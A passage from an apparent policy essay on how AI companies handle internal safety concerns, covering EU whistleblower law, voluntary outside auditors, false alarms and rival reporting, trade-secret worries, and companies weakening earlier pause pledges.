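EU law protects a wider range of people. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, it covers job applicants, contractors, trainees, volunteers and suppliers as well as employees. They can report to the authorities, but the law protects disclosures to the media only in limited circumstances, such as imminent danger to the public. The law mainly concerns breaches of EU law, so it may not protect someone who reports an unexplained anomaly.

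Outside auditors could check how companies handle safety concerns. According to Reuters, the White House announced on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and to form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Both commitments are voluntary, and neither deadline had passed as of December 5. Auditors might find out whether triage favors senior staff if they could read a random sample of dropped concerns without knowing who had raised them. They would add little if they only confirmed that a reporting policy existed.

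### False alarms, feuds and paper rules

Every remedy that gets more concerns investigated also produces more false alarms. Suppose a company receives 20 reports a week, of which 4 are real problems, and a new hotline brings in 30 more, of which 3 are real. The company could then catch 7 problems instead of 4, but the share of reports that are right falls from 20% to 14%. Unless it hires more investigators, the existing ones will have a longer queue and more reason to favor reports from people they know. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's advice to companies, predicts more internal complaints as AI agents spread, so the queue may grow even without a new hotline.

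People can also use reports against rivals. A team competing with another for computing time could report every oddity in the other's model. If a report can pause a run, the other team may lose a day at no loss to the sender. OpenAI doesn't protect people who make claims they know to be false, but that exclusion doesn't cover true reports about trivial faults. Punishing the sender would frighten honest people, so it would be better for the company to apply the same threshold for a pause to every team. None of the studies here measures how often such feuds happen.

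Companies also worry about their secrets. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose such secrets, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53, which includes such protections. The worry about secrets is reasonable when staff report a problem to a newspaper, but much less so when they report it to a colleague in Compliance.

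AI companies can easily withdraw safety promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. OpenAI could also weaken or drop its 30-minute rule after a few expensive pauses that turn out to be unnecessary, particularly if one held up a senior researcher's project. The company could record each severe alert, whether staff paused the activity, and the job level of anyone who persuaded them not to. An auditor could then check whether the rule applied to everyone.
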